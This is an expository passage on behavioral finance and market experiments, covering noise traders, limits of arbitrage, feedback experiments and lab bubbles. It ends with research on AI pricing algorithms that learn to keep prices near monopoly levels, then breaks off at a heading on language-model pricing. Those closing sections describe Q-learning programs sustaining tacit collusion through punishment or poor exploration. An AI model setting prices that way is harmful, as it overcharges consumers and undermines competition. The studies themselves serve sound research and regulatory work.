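The price averages 0.70, even though noise traders are optimistic and everybody can work out that the dividends are worth 1.00. Optimism alone would raise the price to 1.20, but the risk that noise traders' mood will change lowers it by 0.50. If their errors averaged zero, the price would average 0.50.

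At a price of 0.70, an informed investor expects to gain 0.30 more per unit than in the safe asset, with a standard deviation of only 0.10. Real investors would buy more at that price, and those in the example don't only because they are assumed to be extremely cautious. The example illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate of the discount on a real asset.

### How noise traders can earn more

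The table shows the example's results for different errors. Holdings are in units per investor, and the two groups' holdings average 1 because there is one unit for each investor.

| Noise traders' error | Price | Informed investors hold | Noise traders hold | Extra return per unit | Noise traders' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.70 | −0.56 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
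| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 1.2 | 0.90 | −0.2 | 2.2 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Noise traders buy most when the asset is expensive and least when it is cheap. Friedman thought this bad timing would ruin them. But they are usually optimistic, so they usually hold more of an asset that pays extra. Noise traders earn 0.08 more per person than informed investors, averaged over all possible errors and weighted by how likely each error is.

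In general, their average lead is

ρ* − (1 + r)²(ρ*² + σ²)/(2γμσ²).

With the other numbers unchanged, this is positive when ρ* is between 0.2 and 0.8. Less optimistic noise traders don't hold enough of the asset to make up for their poor timing, and more optimistic ones raise its price so much that little extra return is left. Noise traders who are pessimistic on average always earn less than informed investors.

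Oddly, this result has investors earning a reward for bearing a risk that serves no purpose. Dividends never change, so the economy as a whole faces no risk, and the noise traders' own changes of mood create the risk they are rewarded for bearing. They also bear more of it than they would choose if they understood it, so they are worse off than informed investors despite their higher returns. De Long and colleagues add that, as with overconfident investors, higher average returns do not guarantee long-run survival.

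The argument depends on investors having short lives. An investor who never had to sell could buy an unsafe unit for 0.70, sell a safe unit short for 1, and use the dividends from the first to pay those owed on the second forever. She would keep 0.30 without any risk, and investors like her would raise the unsafe unit's price to 1. De Long and colleagues interpret short lives as representing institutions such as regular performance reviews, which make even patient fund managers care about next year's price.

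The arbitrage is also less attractive when errors last. In the example, if 90% of one generation's error carries over to the next, the standard deviation of the price is 1.8 times as large for the same spread of errors. Informed investors can't count on the price returning to normal by the time they sell, so a large mispricing may offer them only a small expected profit.

### What the model lets investors borrow

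Loewenstein and Willard (2006), in *The Limits of Investor Behavior*, objected that these results come from unusual assumptions about the safe asset and liability, not from noise traders' psychology. Investors in the model can withdraw unlimited goods from the safe asset, including goods that nobody put in. The price of the unsafe asset can also fall below zero, although the asset always pays a dividend and an owner could throw it away.

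Loewenstein and Willard showed that the price gap disappears if withdrawals are limited and owners cannot lose more than they paid. It also disappears if supply and demand determine the riskless interest rate, which the model holds fixed. The Robert H. Smith School of Business's *Limits of Investor behavior* (2007) quotes Loewenstein as saying that the model "looks reasonable at first glance". Their proof uses little more than budgets and the requirement that markets clear, and it assumes almost nothing about how investors behave. Like Becker's argument about demand, it derives a prediction from what people can afford.

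Negative prices are probably the less serious problem. In the example, the price would have to fall seven standard deviations below its average to become negative, and De Long and colleagues also had a version with only positive prices and consumption. The assumption of unlimited borrowing is harder to defend. The objection shows that their model doesn't prove that two identical streams of dividends can sell at different prices forever in an economy with realistic limits. But an arbitrageur with limited money and a deadline could still lose money because of noise traders, and many price gaps in real markets have lasted for years.

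De Long and colleagues' longest example is the closed-end fund, which owns a portfolio of shares and has a fixed number of its own shares. Investors can sell the fund's shares to each other but can't return them to the fund. Anyone can add up what the portfolio is worth, yet funds usually sell for less, and the discount varies. Managers' fees and unpaid taxes explain only part of this. The noise trader model also explains why discounts on different funds move together, and why they shrink when a fund announces that it will let investors cash in their shares. It implies that promoters will start new funds when investors are unusually optimistic and existing funds sell for more than their portfolios are worth.

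### Clients who withdraw after a loss

In De Long and colleagues' model, arbitrageurs limit their trades because they will soon have to sell. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, examined how arbitrageurs' clients might force them to sell. Most arbitrageurs are specialists who invest other people's money, and their clients cannot easily judge what they are doing.

Shleifer and Vishny begin with two contracts for the same German bonds, one traded in London at 240,000 marks and the other in Frankfurt at 245,000. An arbitrageur buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits 6,500 marks with the exchanges as security. If the prices meet, she makes 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, she has to deposit another 5,000 marks at once. The trade is now twice as attractive, but her clients see only a loss. They may reasonably conclude that she is less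 competent than they thought and take their money elsewhere.

In the model, an asset is worth 1, and everyone learns this in period 3. Until then, noise traders are too pessimistic. Without arbitrageurs, the price would be 0.70 in period 1, and in period 2 it would either recover to 1 or fall to 0.60. Arbitrageurs start with 0.20 in clients' money. If they spend it all on the asset in period 1, they raise the price to 0.90.

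If pessimism deepens, the arbitrageurs' investments lose value. Clients then withdraw more money, so that capital falls by a times the percentage loss on the asset. With a = 1.2, capital in period 2 is

F = 0.2 × [1 − 1.2 × (1 − p/0.9)],

and the price is p = 0.6 + F. Solving the two equations gives p = 0.764 and F = 0.164. The asset has lost 15% and the arbitrageurs' capital 18%, so they have to sell about 4% of their units. Anyone who could buy at this price would make 31% by period 3, compared with 11% for those who bought in period 1.

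The same equations give the results for other kinds of clients, assuming that arbitrageurs again invest everything in period 1.

| What clients do after the loss | Price in period 2 | Capital left | Units held (0.222 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all the lost money | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| Neither add nor withdraw (a = 1) | 0.771 | 0.171 | 0.222 |
| Withdraw a little (a = 1.2) | 0.764 | 0.164 | 0.214 |
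| Withdraw more (a = 2) | 0.720 | 0.120 | 0.167 |
| Withdraw everything (a = 3) | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |

Nervous clients can therefore force arbitrageurs out of the market when the mispricing is greatest. Arbitrageurs who fear this also invest less against the mispricing earlier. With a = 1.2 and an even chance that pessimism will deepen, they keep 13% of their money in cash in period 1, and the price is 0.874 instead of 0.90.

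Friedman's claim holds on average in this model, because arbitrageurs usually make money and bring prices closer to fundamental value. But they lose money when prices are furthest from that value, which is also when they do the least to correct the mispricing. A forecaster who relied on their average influence would underestimate how large the worst mispricings can be.

Some funds stop clients from withdrawing for a year or more, and an arbitrageur investing her own money might buy when others have to sell. Shleifer and Vishny think such arbitrageurs are scarce, because arbitrage requires specialized knowledge and people who have it have probably invested already. They also point out that lenders can demand their money back sooner than clients do.

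### Prices that should have matched

In 1907 Royal Dutch and Shell agreed to divide their combined profits 60 to 40, while their shares continued to trade separately. Royal Dutch should therefore always have been worth 1.5 times as much as Shell. Kenneth Froot and Emil Dabora's *How Are Stock Prices Affected by the Location of Trade?* (1999) shows that between 1980 and 1995 the actual ratio ranged from about 35% below 1.5 to about 15% above it.

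In 1997, when Royal Dutch was 8 to 10% too expensive relative to Shell, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) bet that the gap would close. It bought Shell and sold Royal Dutch short, in positions totaling 2.3 billion dollars. The gap then roughly doubled. LTCM had made many similar bets, and it began 1998 with about 4.7 billion dollars of its own and more than 120 billion of borrowed money. After Russia defaulted in August, most of the gaps it had bet on widened at once, and it lost nearly all its capital within weeks. Fourteen banks put in 3.6 billion dollars to prevent a sudden liquidation. LTCM's forecast proved correct when Royal Dutch and Shell merged their shares in 2005, but the fund no longer existed by then.

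Arbitrageurs had a much clearer deadline with Palm, a maker of handheld computers. In March 2000 its owner, 3Com, sold about 5% of Palm to the public and said it would give its own shareholders the rest later that year, about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have cost at least one and a half times as much as a Palm share. On the first day Palm closed at 95.06 dollars and 3Com at 81.81, so investors implicitly valued the rest of 3Com at about minus 61 dollars a share, even though 3Com had about 10 dollars a share in cash.

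In *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (2003), Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler explain that few people could exploit this absurd valuation because so few Palm shares were available to borrow. It lasted about two months. It disappeared before the distribution, as people could have predicted with simple multiplication.

GameStop, a chain of video game shops, had no such partner to compare its price with. Its shares closed at about $17 on January 4, 2021, and at $347 on January 27, as small investors encouraged each other online to buy. Hedge funds had sold more GameStop shares short than were available for public trading. One of them, Melvin Capital, lost more than half its value that month. By February 19 the share price had fallen to about $41. The short sellers were right that the January price would not last, but those who had to buy back shares at the peak did not profit from the fall.

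A more recent gap involved Strategy, a software company formerly called MicroStrategy, whose main asset is bitcoin. In mid-2025 the company's stock market value was roughly twice the value of its bitcoin. The investor James Chanos publicly recommended selling the shares short and buying bitcoin, a trade that required no opinion about what bitcoin itself was worth. In November, when the ratio had fallen to about 1.2, he said he had closed the position. Strategy had meanwhile sold new shares at the higher price to buy more bitcoin, and many other companies copied it. This is much what De Long and colleagues' theory of closed-end funds would predict.

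These cases show that two prices can stay out of line even when simple arithmetic links them, and that the obstacle differs from case to case. Palm's short sellers could not find enough shares to borrow, and LTCM could not hold its positions long enough for the prices to converge. Both cases are famous because they are extreme, so they cannot show how often such gaps occur.

### Joining the noise traders

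Informed investors do not always bet against a mispricing. Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel's *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004) examined hedge funds' reported shareholdings from 1998 to 2000. On the whole, the funds invested heavily in technology shares while prices were rising, and they sold many of these shares before each stock's price fell. Their trading therefore did not restrain the rise in prices.

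Tiger Management, one of the largest hedge funds, refused to buy technology shares. Its clients withdrew more than 7 billion dollars, and at the end of March 2000, about three weeks after the Nasdaq index peaked, it announced that it would close. Shleifer and Vishny's model closely matches what happened to Tiger. It is harder to apply to the funds that bought technology shares during the bubble, because the model's arbitrageurs can only decide how much to bet on a correction. A forecaster who assumed that informed investors always push prices toward fundamental value would have been wrong about the direction of their trades for most of 1999.

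Arbitrage seems to work better against small, repeated mispricings. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff's *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016) followed 97 characteristics of shares that researchers had found to predict returns. Compared with returns in the original data, trading on these characteristics earned 26% less in the years after that data ended and 58% less after publication.

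The first drop occurred before most investors could have read the research, which suggests that some of the original findings were partly luck. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop to investors who learned of the patterns and traded on them. The remaining effect was larger among shares that are risky or expensive to trade, as expected if arbitrageurs stop where their costs exceed their profits. A published pattern is therefore likely to continue in the same direction at about half its original size.

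### The market as a whole

An investor who thinks one oil company is overpriced can sell it and buy another. The whole stock market has no similar substitute, so arbitrage should be weaker there. In *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021), Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimate that moving one dollar from bonds into American shares raises the total value of shares by about five dollars.

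For example, a single fund might own all shares, worth 80 dollars, and 20 dollars in bonds, with rules that require it to keep 80% of its money in shares. If an outsider buys one dollar's worth of shares from the fund, the fund then has 21 dollars in bonds and cash, so it must hold 84 dollars in shares. This is possible only if share prices rise. All shares, including the outsider's, are then worth 85 dollars, although nobody has learned anything new about companies' profits.

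The result depends heavily on how strictly the fund follows its rule. If it lowered its target by a tenth of a percentage point for every 1% rise in share prices, the total value would rise by about 3 dollars instead of 5. Companies could also respond to high prices by issuing new shares. Whether the estimate of five is right depends on how much investors react to prices, which is hard to measure because the news that leads people to buy also changes what shares are worth. Gabaix and Koijen try to avoid this problem by using purchases and sales specific to individual large investors, but critics doubt that this fully separates demand from news.

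Standard theories imply that purchases have a far smaller effect on prices, because they assume that investors would sell heavily after a rise not justified by news. One reply is that a weak reaction can be sensible, since a high price is a reason to sell only to the extent that it predicts low returns, and in the data it predicts them only weakly. If so, demand can be inelastic even without rigid rules or irrational investors. Either way, forecasting the level of the stock market requires knowing who is buying and how potential sellers will respond.

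### Forecasting a correction

Relative prices are easier to forecast, provided something will eventually make the two prices converge. The distribution of Palm shares to 3Com shareholders did this on a known date. A closed-end fund's promise to pay out its portfolio and the expiry of a futures contract have the same effect. Given such a date, a forecaster can predict which way the gap will move and roughly when, without knowing why anyone overpaid.

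The predicted direction may still be a good bet without a date, but timing strongly affects whether anyone acts on it. Closing a 10% gap earns 10% if it takes a year and about 1.2% a year if it takes eight, which may not cover the cost of borrowing shares. When investors expect a slower correction, they commit less money to it, and the gap is likely to last longer. Predicting how long requires knowing how much capital the arbitrageurs have, what they owe, and how patient their clients are.

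## Markets driven by forecasts of their own prices

Someone who buys a share to resell it has to forecast its price, and her purchase helps set that price. Economists call this effect of forecasts on prices "expectation feedback". It is positive if higher forecasts raise the price and negative if they lower it. Someone predicting the market can often tell the sign without knowing anything about individual traders. The sign strongly influences whether the market corrects traders' forecasting mistakes or magnifies them.

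Independent mistakes mostly cancel in a large group, as the random choices of Becker's households do. Hommes (2013) notes in *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity* that John Muth relied on this in 1961 when he introduced rational expectations, the assumption that people's forecasts are right on average. Muth added that the theory would need changes if errors were strongly correlated. Many errors are, because documented psychological biases push most people in the same direction.

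### One mistaken forecaster out of six

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, compared markets that differed only in the sign of the feedback. Apart from a little random noise, the price in each period was

price = 60 ± (20/21) × (average forecast − 60).

With the minus sign, the equation describes the market for a crop. Farmers decide how much to plant long before they sell, so they plant more when they expect a high price, and the larger harvest lowers the price. Economists call this the cobweb model, and early on they used it to explain cycles in pig prices.

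The plus sign applies to a share. Suppose the share pays 3 per period, after an allowance for risk, and savings earn 5% per period. Someone who expects to resell the share for 70 next period will pay (70 + 3)/1.05, or about 69.5. Its fundamental value is 60, because 3 is 5% of 60.

If the average forecast is 70, the crop sells for about 50.5, and forecasters can see that they were badly wrong. With the same average forecast, the share sells for about 69.5, so the forecast turns out to be almost right.

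Haltiwanger and Waldman (1985), in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality*, analyzed what happens when only some people make mistakes. If actions are strategic substitutes, meaning that more of an action by some people gives others a reason to do less of it, rational people counteract the mistakes. If actions are strategic complements, meaning that they reinforce one another, rational people do better by partly copying the mistakes, which magnifies them.

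The price rule above illustrates the difference. Suppose some of six forecasters always predict 70, and the rest know this and predict the resulting price exactly.

| Forecasters who say 70 | Price with negative feedback | Price with positive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 59.1 | 67.7 |
| 3 | 56.8 | 69.1 |
| 6 | 50.5 | 69.5 |

With positive feedback, one mistaken forecaster causes most of the error that six would. If the other five forecast 60, the price would be 61.6, so they would have to raise their forecasts to match it, which would raise the price again. Their forecasts match the price only when both reach 67.7. With negative feedback, the other five lower their forecasts, which raises the price back toward 60.

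### Fast agreement on the wrong price

Heemeijer and colleagues ran 13 markets of six people each at the University of Amsterdam. Six markets had negative feedback and seven had positive feedback. For 50 periods, participants forecast the next price and earned more for more accurate forecasts. They did not trade, see each other's forecasts or know the price rule.

With negative feedback, prices swung widely for a few periods and then stayed close to 60. With positive feedback, forecasts converged within two or three periods, but usually at the wrong price, and most prices then drifted slowly above and below 60. In one market that Hommes describes, forecasts first converged at around 30. Heemeijer and colleagues report that prices were significantly closer to 60 with negative feedback in 44 of the 48 periods from the third onward.

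Participants in both positive and negative feedback markets earned close to the maximum, according to *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004). Forecasts can therefore be very accurate even when the price is far from fundamental value.

If people always forecast the last price, prices would converge equally fast with positive and negative feedback. The gap between the price and 60 would shrink by about 5% per period and take 14 periods to halve. But people forecast differently in the two kinds of market. Heemeijer and colleagues could describe 40 of the 78 participants with a very simple rule. With negative feedback, these participants mostly forecast a price between the last price and 60. With positive feedback, they mostly averaged the last price with their own last forecast and extended the recent trend.

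With positive feedback, extending the trend is sensible when others do it too. Suppose the price has risen from 50 to 52 and everyone forecasts 54. The next price is 54.3, so the trend seems to be real. If everyone keeps extending the latest change, the price passes 60 three periods later and doesn't turn back until it is above 69. With negative feedback, the same forecast produces a price of 65.7, and people soon stop extending the trend.

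Hommes reproduced both patterns with a model in which people switch to whichever of four simple rules has recently forecast best. Trend-following rules forecast best when feedback is positive, so people adopt them, which keeps the price away from its fundamental value. Competition between forecasting rules therefore does not necessarily make prices more accurate.

Thirteen markets are a small sample, and positive feedback can be weaker than in this experiment. For example, an investor who plans to keep the share for 20 periods collects most of its value in dividends, so she will pay only about 63.8 even if she expects to resell it for 70. Evans, Hommes and colleagues predict in *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?* that prices are more volatile when people forecast over shorter horizons, and their laboratory results matched this prediction.

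Crop prices also fluctuate more in practice than they did in the laboratory. Heemeijer and colleagues suggest that speculators, who add positive feedback, may be responsible in some established commodity markets. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it because its crop markets had no speculators.

### Expecting other people to be confused

Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran studied reinforcing actions in a game where groups of four set prices, and they review this work in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* (2005). The more a player expected the others to charge, the more she had to charge to maximize her earnings. After 20 periods, Fehr and Tyran cut the money in the game by two thirds. This lowered the average equilibrium price from 18 to 6 but left everyone's real equilibrium earnings unchanged.

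Some groups saw their possible earnings in real terms, and their prices fell fairly quickly. Other groups saw amounts of money that they had to divide by the average price to find their real earnings. Prices in these groups took much longer to fall, and the players lost roughly half their income while prices were out of equilibrium.

Few people seriously confused money with what it could buy, but many expected others to, and this was enough to make them keep their prices high. To test whether players were confused themselves, Fehr and Tyran had people play against three computers and told them that the computers would respond optimally. Prices then fell quickly even when the earnings were in money terms.

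A later experiment compared this game with one in which players did better by charging less when others charged more. Fehr and Tyran first calculated how long prices would take to adjust if some players expected last period's average price to continue.

| Players | Periods to adjust, reinforcing actions | Periods to adjust, offsetting actions |
|---|---|---|
| All four expect last period's price | 12 | 12 |
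| Three do, and one is fully rational | 11 | 2 |

With offsetting actions, the rational player should cut her price below the new equilibrium to make up for the three who are slow. Fehr and Tyran (2008), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, found that prices adjusted extremely quickly with offsetting actions and very slowly with reinforcing ones. But the reason differed somewhat from the calculation, because about 70% of players with offsetting actions moved straight to the new equilibrium price, which left fewer slow players to make up for.

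Fehr and Tyran think that people reason more carefully when mistakes have worse consequences. This also fits the forecasting experiment, where someone who forecasts 70 when everyone else does is wrong by 19.5 with negative feedback and by 0.5 with positive feedback. If Fehr and Tyran are right, someone predicting a market's equilibrium cannot assume that traders are equally rational in every market.

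Reinforcing actions can also make a mistake permanent. In another version of the game, prices could settle at either a low or a high level, and everyone was better off at the low one. Groups that saw their earnings in money terms drifted to the high level. Some players tried for several periods to bring prices down by charging very little, but this was expensive and they gave up.

### When informed traders can only sell what they own

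A few well-informed traders might be enough to correct a price by buying an asset when it is underpriced and selling it when it is overpriced. Fehr and Tyran describe an experiment by Ananda Ganguly, John Kagel and Donald Moser in which this correction depended on whether the asset was overpriced or underpriced. Traders exchanged an asset that paid 500 if a company succeeded and 50 if it failed. They knew how often such companies succeed and had a prediction from an analyst who was right 80% of the time.

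Suppose only 15% of companies succeed and the analyst predicts success. Out of 100 companies, the analyst would predict success for 12 of the 15 that succeed and 17 of the 85 that fail. The chance of success is therefore 12/29, or 41%, and the asset is worth about 236. Most traders largely ignored the 15% and relied on the analyst, whose prediction alone would imply a value of 410. If instead 85% of companies succeed and the analyst predicts failure, the asset is worth about 314, but someone who considers only the analyst's prediction would value it at 140.

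When most traders valued the asset too little, the price was much closer to the correct value. Each trader had enough money to buy every unit, so a few who understood the problem could bid the price up. When most valued it too much, the price was closer to their mistaken estimate. Traders who knew better could sell the two units they started with but could not sell short. Limits on short selling also kept Palm's share price absurdly high in 2000.

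Even without this obstacle, somebody has to know the right answer for prices to reflect it. Brian Kluger and Steve Wyatt built a market around the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and the host then opens another that hides no prize. Switching to the remaining door doubles the chance of winning, but most people stay with their first choice. An asset that includes the right to switch should therefore cost twice as much as one without it. Prices were usually close to this ratio when at least two of the six traders in a group understood the problem, but only a quarter of the groups had two such traders.

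### A bubble in an asset of known value

In the markets discussed so far, the asset paid out once and then became worthless. Smith, Suchanek and Williams (1988), in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, ran double auctions for an asset that paid dividends over several periods, usually 15. Each dividend was random, but everyone received the same amount per unit and knew the odds. Traders could buy and resell in every period.

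If each dividend is equally likely to be 0 or 40 cents, the asset's fundamental value is 20 cents times the number of dividends left.

| Period | Fundamental value | Most the asset could still pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 4.40 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In 14 of 22 experiments, prices rose far above fundamental value and then crashed. They typically started near or below fundamental value and peaked in the middle periods. Sometimes they exceeded the most the asset could still pay, as a price of 2.50 would in period 10 of the example. A buyer who paid that much and kept the asset would be certain to lose money.

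Excess demand still partly predicted the next price change, even when fundamental value did not justify the price. When bids equalled offers in one period, the average price tended to fall by one expected dividend in the next, just as fundamental value does. After periods with more bids than offers, the price tended to fall by less or rise.

### Why the double auction does not correct the price

Most of Smith's 1962 double auctions settled near equilibrium. A buyer whose card valued the good at 8 dollars would lose money by paying 9, whatever the other traders did. Each trade also used up one unit of supply and satisfied one buyer's demand, so profitable trades ran out.

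Resale changes this because someone who pays 2 dollars for an asset worth 1.20 can still profit by selling it for 2.20 in the next period. The most she should pay depends on what others will do later, which nobody can write on a card. The no-loss constraint also stops being useful, because a trader cannot tell which purchases will lose money. Buying can then become a reinforcing action, since one person's purchase raises the price and encourages others to expect a further rise.

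Traders could in principle work backward from the end. Nobody should pay more than 20 cents in period 15, so nobody should pay more than 40 cents in period 14, and so on. But this only works if traders are confident that everyone else will reason the same way. Someone who knows the fundamental value but doubts that others will trade on it may do better by buying above that value and reselling before the crash.

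Resale does not fully explain bubbles, because Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott still saw them in 2001 when they prevented traders from buying to resell. They suggested that people in an experiment want to take part, so they trade even when doing nothing would be more profitable.

Confusion about the asset also contributes heavily to these bubbles. In *Thar She Bursts* (2012), Michael Kirchler, Jürgen Huber and Thomas Stöckl found that many participants expected the asset's fundamental value to stay constant, although it was falling. When the experimenters called the asset stock in a gold mine that was running out of gold, prices were much closer to fundamental value. The original experiments may therefore overstate how readily people create bubbles in assets they understand. However, *Bubbles, Crashes and Endogenous Uncertainty in Linked Asset and Product Markets* reports bubbles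 even when dividends came from a firm's profits in a separate laboratory market.

The same 2012 study found that confusion led to overpricing mainly when the amount of cash grew relative to the asset's value. In Smith and colleagues' design, each dividend adds cash to the market and leaves fewer dividends to be paid. If traders in the example start with 3 dollars in cash per unit, they have on average 5 dollars per unit after ten dividends, while the asset's value has fallen from 3 dollars to 1. Gunduz Caginalp, David Porter and Vernon Smith likewise found in *Initial Cash/Asset Ratio and Asset Prices* (1998) that prices were higher when traders started with more cash, even though the asset paid a single dividend at the end.

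Short selling lets traders who know the fundamental value act on it. Fehr and Tyran cite an experiment by Lucy Ackert and colleagues in which each of nine traders could sell up to five borrowed units. Bubbles were smaller and less common, and the average price was very close to fundamental value. But Ernan Haruvy and Charles Noussair found in 2006 that prices could fall below fundamental value when traders were able to sell many units short. Short selling may therefore simply lower prices, which brings them closer to fundamental value only if they were too high.

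### What experience teaches

Bubbles become less common as traders gain experience. In four of the 26 experiments in Smith and colleagues' paper, prices seemed to settle near fundamental value early on, and all four used experienced traders. Bubbles usually disappear when the same group goes through the same market three times. They can disappear even when only a third of the traders have lived through two crashes. But professional stock traders were as likely as students to create a bubble, so the experience that prevents bubbles seems to be quite specific. Fehr and Tyran doubt that investors outside the laboratory often face the same conditions with the same people three times.

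Random traders never gain experience. Miller (2002), in *Don’t Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders*, put programs much like Gode and Sunder's ZI-C traders into a market with two seasons. Sellers could offer new units each season, and buyers could buy in the first season for use in the second. The equilibrium price was 1.70 dollars in both seasons. Human traders had come close to this price within a few repetitions, with an efficiency of at least 95% in every repetition after the first.

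With random traders, prices were typically around 2 dollars in the first season, then fell to about 1.34 dollars at the start of the second. Average efficiency was 87.7%. These traders could not wait for a better price, so buyers competed for the first season's supply to meet their needs for both seasons. By the second season, most of the eager buyers had what they wanted, and sellers had new units. When Miller extended the market to 25 seasons, the average price fell from 2.04 to 0.90 dollars and efficiency was 83%.

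Miller compares this to the late 1990s, when investors bid up the first internet stocks without considering how many more shares companies would issue. His programs show that prices can rise too high and then fall even if no trader follows a trend. But the programs could not resell units or knowingly trade at a loss, so they never paid more than a unit was worth to them. They erred by buying too early, which cannot explain why people pay more for an asset than it could ever return. Miller thought that simple rules for shopping around and planning ahead would be enough to fix his programs. In Smith and colleagues' markets, traders who plan ahead must also predict whether other people will keep buying.

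## Markets whose traders are AI systems

In double auctions, programs that make random offers realize almost as much surplus as people, and programs that adjust a profit margin also bring prices to equilibrium. This is consistent with the idea that budgets and trading rules determine market outcomes, in which case it should matter little whether the traders are people or programs. But these programs ignore how their prices will affect what rivals charge later. Learning algorithms can discover this effect by trial and error, and language models can reason about it in words. In some simulated markets, both have kept prices well above the competitive level.

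### Programs that learn to price

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two pricing programs compete in a simulated market without telling them anything about demand or about each other. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for each action in each situation and updates it from the profit the action brings. The actions were 15 possible prices, and the situation was the pair of prices that the two firms had charged in the previous period. With 225 such pairs, each program kept 3,375 scores. After each period it updated one of them:

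new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation),

where α is the weight on new experience and δ is the value of a profit next period relative to the same profit now. Suppose α = 0.15, δ = 0.95 and the old score is 6. If the program earns 0.33 and the best score in the new situation is 6.4, the score rises to 6.06.

The program usually charges the price with the highest score, but it sometimes picks one at random to learn about the alternatives. In the main experiment, the chance of a random price fell from 100% at the start to 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million.

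The firms sell slightly different products at a unit cost of 1. If they competed only once, each would charge about 1.47, because at that price neither could gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.93. The table gives profits per period, calculated from the experiment's demand formula.

| Prices | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
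| Both charge 1.93 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| A charges 1.66, B charges 1.93 | 0.412 | 0.200 |

Firm A gains 0.075 by undercutting once. If both firms then charge 1.47 for a single period before returning to 1.93, A loses 0.114 in that period, more than it gained. Firms that compete repeatedly can therefore sustain higher prices than they could if they competed only once, provided each expects the other to respond to a price cut.

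With two firms, the programs' average profit ended up 85% of the way from the one-shot level to the monopoly level. With three firms it was 64%, and with four it was 56%. Early experiments with people often found such coordination between two sellers, but rarely among three and almost never among four. Some later groups of three or four people did about as well as the programs.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other typically cut its price to about 1.54, and both were usually back at their old prices after five to seven periods. Undercutting reduced a program's discounted profits by 3 to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the programs had no memory of past prices, or gave little weight to future profits, they priced almost competitively. Calvano and colleagues concluded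 that the programs had learned to collude, which in economics means keeping prices high through the threat of punishment.

### Punishment or poor exploration?

A program may also keep its price high because it never learned what a lower one would earn. It may have tried a low price early on, while its rival was still choosing at random, and recorded a poor score. Once it stops exploring, it never tries that price again, so it never corrects the score. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes experiments by John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes in which programs that learned only from the prices they charged could stay close to the monopoly price. Programs that also worked out what the other prices would have earned priced competitively. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites a similar finding for Q-learning programs that explore enough.

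Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, then switched off learning to examine what each program would do. The high prices and the response to undercutting both reappeared. But in 960 pairs, the rival also cut its price when the other program was forced to raise its own. In nine out of ten pairs, the programs' rules led back to the same prices from every starting point, so a return to high prices after a cut was inevitable and is little evidence of the cut's purpose.

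They also calculated the best strategy against each program. Undercutting for a single period was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as in the original test, but the best strategy earned 17.5% more on average than the program's own. Calvano and colleagues had found much smaller losses from not playing the best strategy, averaging 0.2% in their main experiment, and about half their pairs were playing best responses to each other. The two teams trained their programs under somewhat different rules, which may explain part of the gap.

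What the programs learned worked mainly with the partners they had trained with. The most telling test paired programs with partners from other training runs. Prices were 67% of the way from the one-shot price to the monopoly price in the original pairs, but only 13% in the new ones. Calvano and colleagues had also rematched programs and let them keep learning, and profits fell steeply before partly recovering.

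If no other firm enters the market, a price forecast hardly depends on whether high prices come from threats or from ignorance. The cause matters a great deal if a firm enters with a program that searches harder for profitable strategies, because ignorance would protect high prices much less than a threat that made undercutting unprofitable.

### Training time and German petrol stations

The programs in the 2020 experiment also learned very slowly. At a typical setting they needed 850,000 periods to settle down, or more than a year and a half if they changed prices every minute. For much of that time they would be charging real customers random prices. A firm could train its program in a simulation instead, but the rematching results suggest that what it learned there might not work against a real competitor.

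Newer algorithms learn faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) studied programs that can set any price instead of choosing from a short list. The programs could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or about five weeks at one price a minute. In 36% of simulations, they had learned punishments that made a single-period price cut unprofitable. In the others, the gain from such a cut was typically hundredths of a percent, so even a careful rival would have had little reason to undercut.

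German petrol stations provide evidence from an actual market. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, and Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). They did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station adjusted its prices. Margins rose after adoption only where a station had competitors nearby. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted the software.

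This pattern is consistent with the programs weakening competition. It is hard to explain by better demand estimates alone, because those should also benefit stations without competitors. But the study cannot show whether the programs punished rivals' price cuts or just failed to try cutting prices themselves, and some stations may have been misclassified.

### Language models that set prices

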